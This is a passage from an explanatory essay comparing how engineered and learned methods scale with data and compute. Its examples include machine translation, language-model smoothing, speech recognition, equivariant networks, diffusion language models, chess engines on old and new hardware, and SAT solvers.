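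Koehn and Knowles note that in earlier work, each doubling of data had raised the BLEU scores of phrase-based systems by a roughly fixed amount. That can't continue forever, because BLEU can't exceed 100, and nobody knows what score a perfect translator would get. Without that figure, the scores can't be converted into an error that falls towards a known floor, so these gains are not slopes in the sense of the crossing-curves formula.

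Phrase-based translation had itself been a famous success of scale. Saphra and colleagues recall a 2005 talk in which Franz Och, one of its inventors, showed the accuracy of Google's system rising with every increase in training text, up to more than a trillion words. Many researchers tried to add grammar and meaning to such systems, which often helped with small datasets, but by the end of its life Google's statistical system was still a table of phrases. Koehn and Knowles note, however, that systems with syntax had done better for some language pairs, such as Chinese and English. Phrase-based systems kept improving with scale until neural translation abruptly ended their decade of growth, which Saphra and colleagues attribute partly to new hardware.

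### The same amount of text, a different winner

The crossing at 15 million words doesn't carry over to other kinds of text. Koehn and Knowles also trained German-to-English systems on five separate collections. With only 3 million words of software text, the neural system scored 42.1 and the phrase-based system 39.8. With 18 million words of legal text, the neural system scored lower, 31.1 to 34.4. Sentence length may be part of the reason, since the software sentences averaged 9 words and the legal ones 25. In the English-to-Spanish experiment, the full-size neural system scored lower than the phrase-based one on sentences of more than 60 word pieces.

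The phrase-based systems also translated unfamiliar material better. When Koehn and Knowles trained both systems on medical text and tested them on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based one 10.2. The neural output was often fluent but unrelated to the original. A network trained on translations of the Koran rendered the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". Phrase-based systems tended to leave unfamiliar words in German, and the one trained on medical text translated the same sentence as "Schaue by dich around".

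Adding bad data can reverse a crossing. Khayrallah and Koehn started with clean German–English text, on which the neural system led the phrase-based one 27.2 to 24.0. When they added an equal amount of raw text collected from the web, the phrase-based score rose to 25.2, but the neural score fell to 17.3. The most damaging flaw they tested was a German sentence paired with a copy of itself instead of a translation. Adding such pairs in an amount equal to 5% of the clean data lowered the neural score to 17.6 and barely changed the phrase-based score.

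A phrase table is less vulnerable to such copies because it keeps correct translations alongside the bad ones, and the language model can score output higher when it looks like English. A neural network trained on the copies has to learn when to translate and when to repeat the input. A learning curve plotted against words of training text therefore assumes that the added words are about as good as the earlier ones, which is often untrue of text from the web.

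### Tuning the network for little data

Koehn and Knowles mostly used their neural software's default settings, which suited large datasets. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) asked how much these settings contributed to the neural system's poor results on small datasets. They took German-to-English translations of TED talks, containing 3.2 million English words, and repeatedly halved the data until 100,000 words remained. They then changed the network step by step, without adding other text or pretraining.

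| System | BLEU at 100,000 words | BLEU at 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, close to Koehn and Knowles's settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer general techniques | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + smaller vocabulary | 12.1 | not reported |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other settings | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The newer general techniques included a deeper network and several methods that make training more stable or discourage memorisation. They raised the score by 6 or 7 points with both 100,000 and 3.2 million words of training data. The other changes raised it by 9.4 points at the smaller size but only about 1 point at the larger.

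Of these changes, the smaller vocabulary helped most. The network works with pieces of words, and many of the roughly 14,000 pieces in its original list appeared only a few times in so little text. A list of 2,000 shorter pieces gave it more examples of each. Heavier dropout added another 3.5 points. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and here it also removed whole words at random, to prevent the network from simply memorising particular sentences. Smaller batches, which update the network after less text, added 0.3 points. A different learning rate, fewer layers and stronger label smoothing, which discourages the network from giving any one word too high a probability, together added 0.7.

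The tuned network beat the phrase-based system at all six data sizes. With the old settings, the network still trailed slightly at 3.2 million words, so tuning moved the crossing from above 3.2 million words to below 100,000, more than a thirtyfold change on the same data. The curves may still cross at a smaller size, because the tuned network's lead shrank from 6.2 points at the largest size to 0.7 at the smallest, and the phrase-based system might well do better with 50,000 words.

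This is a clear case of the distortion that Thompson and colleagues suspected in NASNet, where a small version performs badly because its design suits a larger one. Between 100,000 and 3.2 million words, the untuned network gained 25.7 points, the tuned one 16.2 and the phrase-based system 10.7. The tuned network still improved faster than the phrase-based system, but much of the untuned curve's steepness came from its very low starting score.

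The result also held for Korean to English, with 2.3 million words of training text. The phrase-based system scored 6.6, the untuned network 2.9 and the tuned network 10.4, even though Sennrich and Zhang had chosen the tuned network's settings for the smallest German dataset.

Sennrich and Zhang's comparison may understate the phrase-based system's performance, because they overhauled only the network and gave the phrase-based system no extra text for its language model. In Koehn and Knowles's experiment, that text was worth 5.4 points at the smallest training size, far more than the 0.7-point lead of Sennrich and Zhang's tuned network. Sennrich and Zhang correctly reply that neural systems can now learn from untranslated text too, but they did not test which system would gain more from it at 100,000 words.

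Building structure into the network also helped when data was scarce. In *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, Östling and Tiedemann (2017) built a network that translates one source word at a time and predicts where to insert the result. They trained it with word alignments from the same program that their phrase-based system used. With about 70,000 words of Spanish–English text from a religious magazine, the standard network scored 3.0, the structured network 17.0 and the phrase-based system 35.7, so the added structure closed less than half of the gap.

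Sennrich and Zhang tried a milder form of built-in structure, an added component that gives the network a more direct route from each source word to its translation. With 100,000 words of training data, it raised the partly tuned network's score by 0.6 points but did not improve the fully tuned network, so the earlier gain had come from making up for poor settings.

### A crude word-counting method catches up

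A similar contest took place within phrase-based translation, between two ways of building the language model. Both count how often short sequences of words occur in a large collection of text. Most possible sequences never occur, even in a huge collection, but a good translation may contain some of them. *Kneser–Ney smoothing*, the leading solution to this problem, takes some probability from the sequences that appear in the text and shares it among those that don't.

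Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) introduced a much cruder method, called Stupid Backoff, in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. Suppose the model has to score "tea" after "a nice cup of". If that five-word sequence is in the training data, the score is the share of times that "tea" follows those four words. If it isn't, the model drops the first word, looks up "nice cup of tea" and multiplies the result by a penalty. It keeps dropping words until it finds a match. The penalty can be the same constant every time, as Brants and colleagues explain in a 2008 patent application. The scores don't add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities.

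Brants and colleagues reported that Stupid Backoff did worse than Kneser–Ney on small collections and came close to it as the text grew, but not that it did better on the same amount of text. This fits the theory section, since careful assumptions about unseen sequences matter less when more sequences have been seen. Lin and Dyer (2010), in *Data-Intensive Text Processing with MapReduce*, explain that Stupid Backoff won because it was simple enough to train on more text, up to 2 trillion words, which produced the better language model in the end.

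The two curves converged when plotted against data, but the crude method could still perform better for a given amount of computation. That advantage depended on the software of the time. Saphra and colleagues describe how KenLM, an efficient program for building language models, helped an academic group with modest hardware win a 2013 competition in translating into English. By 2014, better engineering had allowed other researchers to build a model with the more careful Kneser–Ney method from 975 billion words, almost the same scale as the crude method.

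### Neural networks enter speech recognition

Neural networks took over speech recognition in two stages, and the first replaced only one part of the older system. A hidden Markov model, which Sutton counts among the winners of an earlier contest, needs a measure of how well each of its states matches a short slice of sound. Most systems used *Gaussian mixtures* for this, which describe the typical sound of each state as a combination of bell curves. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes replacing the mixtures with a neural network that takes several slices at once as input and estimates the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model still handles how sounds follow one another.

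Hinton and colleagues report that deep networks beat Gaussian mixtures on a variety of tests, sometimes by a large margin. On Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, a network trained on 309 hours of speech made about a third fewer word errors. An earlier network, trained on 24 hours of spoken business searches, had cut errors by 16%. The networks' advantage seems to have grown with the data, as the crossing-curves model predicts, but these two results don't form a learning curve because the tasks differed and the later network had up to nine hidden layers and distinguished 9,304 sound states instead of 761.

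At Google, a neural network trained on 5,780 hours of voice searches and dictation made 23% fewer word errors than the best Gaussian-mixture system, even though the mixture system was trained on significantly more speech. None of the tests discussed here includes an amount of training speech at which the mixture systems won.

Researchers had already combined neural networks with hidden Markov models in the 1990s, but those hybrids had far fewer layers and represented sounds in context less directly. The later, more successful systems had a better design as well as more data and computing, and the comparisons don't separate the effects of these changes.

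In the second takeover, the hybrid was the older method. An *end-to-end* recogniser drops the hidden Markov model and uses one network trained to turn sound directly into text. Luescher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, compared the two designs on recordings of people reading books aloud. Both used the same general type of neural network to process the sound. With all 960 hours of training speech, the hybrid made 15% fewer word errors on the clean test recordings and 40% fewer on the harder ones. Its lead was larger with only 100 hours.

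The hybrid's built-in structure thus helped most when data was scarce, but the curves had not crossed by 960 hours, and two data sizes are too few to reliably predict where they would. Luescher and colleagues trained both systems without data augmentation, which makes extra examples by altering existing recordings. As with translation from 100,000 words, the end-to-end system may have needed a different training method as much as more speech.

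## Whether built-in knowledge changes the slope

Poor settings made Sennrich and Zhang's untuned translation network seem to learn faster than it did. Tuning each method carefully and fitting a power law to its results is a fairer test of whether methods with less built-in knowledge have steeper curves. Researchers have mostly run this test on neural networks with different amounts of built-in structure. None of these networks is an engineered method, but they can be much more alike than a phrase table and a neural translator, which makes the effect of the structure easier to isolate.

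### Designs with the same slope

Hestness and colleagues trained networks on samples of a large dataset. They roughly doubled the sample size at each step, over a total range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold, and searched for the best model size each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

| Task | Designs tested | Slope against data |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | One | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | Two, one of them at two depths | 0.0656 (± 1%) |
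| Image classification | One family | 0.309 |
| Speech recognition | Two | 0.299 (± 0.7%) |

The slope varied a lot between tasks, but hardly between designs in the two fields where Hestness and colleagues compared them. For next-word prediction they used LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, and highway networks, which update their memory quite differently. Going from two layers to four made the LSTM about 1.5% less accurate but did not change the slope. In a model that predicts characters, a different training algorithm cut the error by about 5%, but the slope only moved from 0.094 to 0.095.

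Without floors, designs with equal slopes have parallel curves that never cross, as in the third example in the first section. A design that is 5% better on a small sample is then 5% better on any larger one, so Hestness and colleagues suggested that researchers could explore new designs on small datasets.

The measurements don't show whether engineered and learned methods would also have equal slopes, because both comparisons were between general-purpose networks with similar amounts of built-in knowledge of language or speech. Even when slopes agree closely, the curves could still cross if the starting gap is tiny. If each next-word slope could be off by 1% in either direction, two of them could differ by 0.0013. With that difference, a 1.5% gap would close after about 85,000 times as much data, but the experiment covered only a 400-fold range.

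The slopes also depend on how researchers measure them. For images, the slope was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when the right label could be anywhere in its top five. For translation, two networks of fixed size had slopes of 0.36 and 0.30 above an error floor, but letting the network grow with the data gave a slope of 0.128 and a longer stretch of steady improvement. Two slopes are comparable only if they use the same measure of error and the same rule about model size.

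### Dropping convolution and reading order

Sutton said that modern vision networks still used only a few pieces of built-in knowledge, including convolution. A vision transformer drops most of convolution's built-in structure. It cuts an image into patches and learns from data how they relate to one another. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) found that large vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks after pretraining on 1.3 million images, but better after pretraining on 300 million. The curves cross as the model predicts, though with data rather than compute on the horizontal axis.

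Smith and colleagues (2023) replied in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* by pretraining a newer convolutional design on 4 billion images. It matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. Earlier convolutional networks had fallen behind, but not because of a limit inherent in convolution. A better design shifted the structured method's curve, and more compute moved the method further along it.

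Autoregressive language models have a built-in left-to-right order, which masked diffusion models lack. In the experiments from the first section, the diffusion model outperformed the autoregressive model after hundreds of passes over the same text.

Prabhudesai and colleagues explain the crossing with a formula for how much rereading is worth. If a model makes E passes through U distinct tokens, the text is worth as much as

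U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

fresh tokens, where R is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. As the number of passes grows, this approaches U·(1 + R) and stops. Earlier work had found R to be about 15 for autoregressive models, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found about 500 for diffusion models. However often an autoregressive model rereads 100 million tokens, it therefore gets the benefit of at most about 1.6 billion. The limit for a diffusion model is about 50 billion.

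The autoregressive model's floor here comes from the shortage of text. Predicting from left to right assumes nothing false about language, because the probability of any passage is exactly the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. But a passage of L tokens gives an autoregressive model only L beginnings to predict from, while a diffusion model can train on it with any of 2^L combinations of tokens hidden. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by adding altered versions of the text to autoregressive training, and concluded that the diffusion model's advantage comes from training on many different token orders.

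According to the power law in the first section, ten times as much distinct text raises the compute at the crossing about 150-fold. Developers with plenty of text usually increase model size and text in equal proportion, which raises compute 100-fold for ten times the text. If the power law held at larger sizes, these developers would fall further short of the crossing as they scaled up. They would reach it only if they ran out of new text while their compute kept growing. This is a long extrapolation, though, because modern language models train on trillions of tokens.

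*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports a crossing at a much larger scale. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters each made about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on programming tests. In smaller experiments, the crossing came earlier with larger models and slightly later with better-quality text. Adding noise to the autoregressive model's input helped it, but it still did worse than the diffusion model. Both this paper and Prabhudesai and colleagues used training settings that other researchers had tuned for autoregressive models, so the diffusion models may have overtaken sooner with settings tuned for them. But diffusion models need more compute to train and run, and the autoregressive model was still ahead at the end of training when the data had 96 billion distinct tokens.

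### Building a symmetry into the network

Sometimes people know a fact about a task that is exactly true. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is *equivariant* to rotation if its outputs always behave this way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the network and g is any rotation. Rotating the input and then applying the network gives the same answer as applying the network and then rotating the output. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Developers can help it learn by adding randomly rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation.

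Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, compared an ordinary transformer with one that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. The task was to predict how between three and ten rigid objects would move as they fell and collided in a simulator. The training budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and the best achievable losses followed power laws:

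ordinary: 1.03·C^(−0.268)

equivariant: 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The equivariant network had about half the ordinary network's loss at every budget. Its fitted slope is slightly shallower, as the crossing-curves model would predict, and the two fitted lines would meet at about 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. But the 95% confidence intervals for the slopes overlap heavily (0.213 to 0.284 for the ordinary network and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant one), so the slopes could be equal, or the equivariant network's could be steeper.

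Although these slopes are similar, the two networks scaled very differently with data and model size. The equivariant network had the larger slope against the number of training tokens alone (0.734 versus 0.379), while the ordinary network had the larger slope against model size alone (0.909 versus 0.348). Compute depends on both tokens and model size, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. Plotting error against only one of these resources would have given a misleading answer about which network scales better.

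Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens. The equivariant network's lead over an ordinary network without data augmentation was largest when there was little data. With augmentation and thousands of passes through the same small dataset, the ordinary network did just as well.

The halved loss may be less of an advantage in practice. At a slope of 0.268, an ordinary network needs about 13 times the compute to halve its loss. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so in the worst case most of its advantage would disappear until someone wrote faster software for it.

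### Steeper curves with more symmetry

A study of molecules found a much larger effect. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which normally requires computationally intensive quantum-mechanical calculations. They tested four network designs that treat rotation in increasingly elaborate ways, using each of 34 million training examples only once.

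| How the network handles rotation | Slope against compute (95% interval) | Slope by a second method | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing built in | 0.142 (0.141–0.143) | 0.146 | 79 million |
| Tracks directions as vectors | 0.173 (0.169–0.178) | 0.195 | 63 million |
| Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 (0.252–0.257) | 0.256 | 8.3 million |
| Tracks more complex geometric shapes | 0.403 (0.401–0.406) | 0.392 | 3.7 million |

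Halving the loss takes about 130 times the compute for the unconstrained network and less than six times for the most structured one. On the fitted curves, the most structured network's loss is about three-quarters of the unconstrained network's at 10^15 operations and less than a quarter of it at 10^17. The advantage of built-in knowledge therefore grows with compute, whereas the crossing-curves model predicts that it shrinks. Zhao and Ren's mathematical analysis, described in the first section, had given the same order of slopes.

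The curves for the last two designs in the table cross with the roles reversed. At 10^15 operations, the network that tracks complex shapes has a fitted loss of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the other, but it overtakes the other at about 1.2 × 10^16 operations.

Teaching the network the symmetry through training, instead of building it in, did not steepen the curve. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with an extra penalty for getting rotated copies of a molecule wrong. This multiplied the compute per example by six but did not change the slope against compute. They also trained it for 100 passes over just 1% of the data, with augmentation. That prevented overfitting and restored the usual slope of about 0.14, but the most structured network's lead kept growing.

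Symmetry may not explain all of the difference. The four networks also differ in depth and in how many neighbouring atoms they include, and the most structured one was tested only at small sizes. A cleaner comparison used a single design and varied only the complexity of the shapes the network could represent. More complex shapes again gave a steeper slope.

The range of compute was also modest. By the paper's formula for compute, one full pass through the data took the unconstrained networks between about 10^15 and 4 × 10^17 operations. The error bars look too narrow as well. For the network that tracks vectors, the second method, which derives the compute slope from separate slopes for data and model size, gives an interval of 0.188 to 0.204, which doesn't overlap with the first interval. The overall ordering still holds, because the gaps between most of the designs are much larger than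 this disagreement.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, the method with the least built-in knowledge. It received raw atomic coordinates, with no built-in symmetry and no information about which atoms are neighbours. Its error soon stopped falling and never reached the power-law part of its curve, so there was no slope to compare.

### Why a true symmetry sets no floor

A correct symmetry rules out only candidate answers that break it, so it never rules out the right answer. This corresponds to the zero-bias case in the theory section. The expert's list of variables in Thompson and colleagues' simulation differs because it leaves out some variables that matter.

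Rotating a scene of falling objects changes what happens next, because gravity still points at the floor. Brehmer and colleagues made the rotational symmetry exact by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Without that input, an equivariant network would have to predict the same motion relative to the table for a ball above it and a ball beside it, and no amount of data would correct the error.

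Zero bias explains why the structured network stays ahead, but not why its slope would be steeper. In the regression example, correct knowledge gave two parallel curves, much like those Brehmer and colleagues measured. According to one theory, the slope is steeper when the data varies in fewer dimensions. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that a molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates and that rotation accounts for only three dimensions. For a molecule of 20 atoms, removing three of the 60 dimensions should change the slope only slightly. They have no theory that accounts for a slope nearly three times as steep.

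Some leading developers have chosen ordinary networks with data augmentation over networks with built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues cite well-known systems for predicting protein structures and the shapes of small molecules, including AlphaFold 3. Even where the symmetry is exact, an ordinary network can be the sensible choice if it runs much faster on existing chips or if engineers find it easier to scale up.

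Few facts about speech or vision are as exact as the symmetry of a molecule. The phonemes and edge detectors in Sutton's examples were approximations, and systems that relied on them missed whatever the approximations left out. The equivariance results are therefore weak evidence about how learned and engineered methods should have compared in speech and vision, but they do contradict the general claim that less built-in knowledge means a steeper curve.

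### How well a short curve fixes the slope

Over a short range, a floor is hard to tell apart from a shallow slope, as the first section's examples showed. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted a vision transformer's error over the first 500 million training images. Slopes from about 0.24 to 0.40, each with its own floor, matched the measurements almost equally well. A slope of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 best predicted the error at one to two billion images.

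That range is as wide as the gap between the last two networks in the table of force fields. The confidence intervals in both equivariance studies leave out this uncertainty, because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling their results and refitting the same formula with the floor fixed at zero. Both groups had some reason to assume a zero floor, since it gave good fits and a deterministic physics problem has no random noise to keep the loss above zero. But a floor well below the lowest measured loss would be hard to detect, and an ordinary network might have a different floor from an equivariant one.

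Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found that within the same family, larger image networks had steeper slopes than smaller ones, while language models' slopes seemed to get shallower with size. A design's slope can therefore change with network size, which matters when a comparison includes one network with up to 79 million parameters and another with only up to 3.7 million.

A fit over two or three orders of magnitude can show which method is ahead in that range and whether its lead is growing, but experiments that end at 10^19 operations can't establish a crossing at 10^27. Brehmer and colleagues make no claims beyond their range, and note that the largest language models of the time used about 10^25 operations, a million times their largest compute budget.

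### Model growth and the effect of tuning

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (September 2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found a change of slope in language models that had nothing to do with knowledge of the task. They started training with a shallower transformer, copied some of its layers partway through, and trained the deeper network from there. They tuned this method and a standard transformer separately and compared them at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations.

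On one collection of web text, growth raised the slope against compute from 0.1113 to 0.1168, and on another from 0.1095 to 0.1146. The standard error of each slope on the first collection was below 0.001. With this difference of about 5%, the compute saving increases with scale. The standard transformer needed 1.30 times the compute to match the grown one at the bottom of the range and 1.55 times at the top. A larger run later landed close to the fitted curve. The slopes depend on the assumption that both methods have the same floor, which Chen and colleagues estimated from the standard transformer alone.

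Hestness and colleagues' measurements were precise enough to detect a 5% difference in slope, so their LSTMs and highway networks probably did scale alike. If they were wrong, it was in generalising from a few designs. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which transformers had a better slope against model size than LSTMs, and suggest that the best use of depth changes as models get larger. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so early in training a deep network uses compute on layers that don't yet help it, and this waste may grow with depth.

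A small change to how the network passes information between groups of layers also steepened the curve, and its saving over the standard transformer rose from 1.12 to 1.25 times. When Chen and colleagues gave the changed network the standard transformer's settings, it was still better, but the improvement in slope disappeared. Poorly chosen settings can therefore make a curve look too shallow, as they did here, or too steep, as they did in the translation experiments. If an engineered method has been carefully tuned for years and a learned method runs on default settings, either effect could produce a difference in their measured slopes.

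## What hand-built systems gained from faster computers

The crossing-curves model requires the engineered method to gain less from compute than the learned one, and in the popular version the engineered curve goes flat. Chess programs and mathematical solvers provide a test of this that the experiments with built-in structure can't, because all the networks in those experiments learn. Most chess programs and solvers contain little or no learning, and people have run them on faster and faster machines for decades.

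### How a program that doesn't learn uses compute

A program with fixed rules can use a faster machine to consider more possibilities or to work in finer detail. A chess program can look further ahead, and a protein-folding program can try more candidate shapes. An oil company that models how seismic waves travel through rock can solve its equations in three dimensions instead of only in two-dimensional slices.

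The gains tend to shrink because the number of possibilities multiplies. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with 10 possible moves at each turn. Looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10^4 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating 10^6. With b moves per turn, the depth a program can reach is

depth = log(positions) / log(b)

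When b is 10, each extra turn of depth takes ten times the compute. If each turn adds about the same playing strength, strength rises by a roughly fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

Better engineering can make this curve steeper. A program that safely ignores most of the weak moves has a smaller b. If it cuts b from 10 to about 3.2, a tenfold increase in compute adds two turns of depth instead of one.

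### Chess programs from 1957 to 2019

Chess players and programs have *Elo ratings*, named after Arpad Elo, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. In the standard formula, which *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores, so beating a stronger opponent raises it more than beating a weaker one.

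Thompson, Ge and Manso gathered records of chess programs from Alex Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006 they used games against people. After that, programs were better than any human, so they used the World Computer Chess Championship. They measured compute as the number of positions a program examined per second, and fitted a line to 31 observations:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 · log10(positions per second)

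A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, enough to score about 80% against the slower program. Compute explained 88% of the variation in ratings. Deep Blue's designers had reached a similar figure, about 200 points per tenfold increase, when planning their hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a very regular rise in ratings over time, with one small jump in 2008 that came partly from new hardware.

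Nearly all of these programs were hand-built, so this is strong evidence against a flat curve for engineered systems. But the line runs through many different programs, and its measure of compute, positions per second, depends partly on software. A programmer can raise it on the same machine by making the evaluation code faster.

### Go, oil and proteins

Thompson, Ge and Manso ran similar regressions for four other fields, including weather forecasting.

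| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | Almost all hand-built |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | Hand-built, later learned |
| BP's offshore exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points of drilling success | 85% | Models of seismic waves |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | Includes AlphaFold 1 and 2 |

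Thompson, Ge and Manso concluded that in these fields, exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance, whereas economists usually assume that output follows a power law in its inputs.

The Go figure is the slope of a single line through programs that used different methods. The data start in 1990 and include older hand-built programs, programs that used Monte Carlo tree search (which judges moves by sampling possible continuations), and the learned systems of the AlphaGo family. The slope therefore mixes the gain from compute with the gain from changing methods, as in Thompson and Greenewald's survey of deep learning. Compute explains only about half of the variation.

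The protein-folding figure is even weaker. Thompson, Ge and Manso reviewed about 200 papers from a regular protein-folding competition and could extract compute figures from only five. Two of those five describe AlphaFold 1 and 2, which are learned systems, and the compute figure for AlphaFold 1 is an estimate based on a similar program.

A separate test in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring the engineered curve. Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers, gave its folding program more compute to calculate more candidate structures for each protein. The text reports gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase, but the regression table lists gains of only 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting scores in the table, between 0.32 and 0.77, fit that scale, so the true gains are probably 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. That is about a tenth of the 6.7 points in the main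 regression, so although more candidates helped, most of the progress in folding must have come from something else.

Thompson, Ge and Manso studied exploratory offshore oil wells. They had planned to compare four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100% from one year to the next, so only BP remained. They calculated the 43-point figure after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year, which they attribute to easier wells running out. The figure also reflects people's choices about where to drill, not just the seismic program.

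### Correlation and cause

Chess ratings, computer speeds and programmers' skill all rose for sixty years, so the regression for chess, like the one for Go, can't separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programming.

Thompson, Ge and Manso defend a causal reading mainly by pointing out that people in these fields run experiments. Forecasters, for example, can let a model run for two hours instead of one and see whether the result improves. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that compute improves performance, but they don't establish the size of the effect, which the slope measures.

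Thompson, Ge and Manso checked the size of these gains by comparing changes in rating with changes in compute, instead of comparing the levels. For chess, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, so it is hardly distinguishable from zero. BP's gain halved to 22 percentage points, while Go's fell only to 209. The researchers point out that the test is harsh because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware.

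The two estimates imply very different shares of chess programs' progress due to compute. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while the base-10 logarithm of their compute grew by 0.14 a year. Compute therefore accounts for 34 of those points, or 90%, if a tenfold increase adds 242 points, but only 13, or about a third, if it adds 93.

Thompson, Ge and Manso also attribute to compute the gains from algorithm changes needed to use it. That is reasonable for estimating what the world would lose if computers stopped getting faster, but wrong for the crossing-curves model, which requires the gain from running an unchanged program on a faster machine.

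### Old chess programs on new machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a hand-built chess program, could search, and matched the results to the speeds of older computers. The program was rated about 3,400 on a modern machine and still reached 2,850, Kasparov's level, at the speed of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. The two speeds he reports imply a gain of about 174 points per tenfold increase in compute. He kept the memory constant, though, so his results may overstate how well the program would have played on the old machines.

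Hippke's next test was based on a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, to run a championship program from 1995 and a current one on both old and new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports that the 1995 champion, Fritz, could not communicate with modern testing software. Rebel 6, a rival program of the period, could, but it lost all 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish, so its rating could not be measured.

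In a longer match on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and won none, which put its rating at about 2,690. On a 1994 computer, its rating had been 2,415. Roughly 200 times the compute had therefore raised its rating by about 274 points, or 119 per tenfold increase. Stockfish's remaining 941-point lead came from better code.

Hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. Processors of similar price became about eight times faster over those years. Running the 2013 version with eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, or 209 per tenfold increase. It needed 32 times the compute to match the 2021 version. Hippke attributes 30–50% of the progress to compute and 50–70% to code.

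Those shares probably overstate compute's contribution. Hippke divided the 189 points by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on an independent list and 631 in the developers' own tests. But both sources compare the versions on equal hardware, so the whole gap is due to code. Adding the 189 points from hardware to the gap before dividing lowers compute's share to between 23% and 33%. He also tested only very fast games.

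Some of what is counted as code was learned. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a sudden jump in Stockfish's strength in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The comparison of the 2013 and 2021 versions therefore includes part of the shift from engineered to learned methods, and it leaves out the compute used to train the network. Rebel and Stockfish 8 have no such network, so they better represent the engineered curve.

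The curve flattens as programs search more positions. Houdini 3, another hand-built program, gained 303 points when its search doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it doubled from about 2 million to 4 million. A single slope for chess programs therefore depends on the range of speeds measured. *Estimating Idea Production* uses a figure from Stockfish's developers equivalent to 329 points per tenfold increase, nearly three times Rebel's gain. Testing a program against other versions of itself also tends to exaggerate rating differences, as Hippke found.

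### Logic solvers and the time leap challenge

Many practical problems, such as checking a circuit design, can be written as a logical formula with yes-or-no variables. A *SAT solver* looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that none exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 with old solvers on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

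| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers (1996–2003), average | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers (2016–2019), average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

New solvers running on twenty-year-old hardware solved 94 problems on average, while twenty-year-old solvers running on new hardware solved 80. Both groups solved 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

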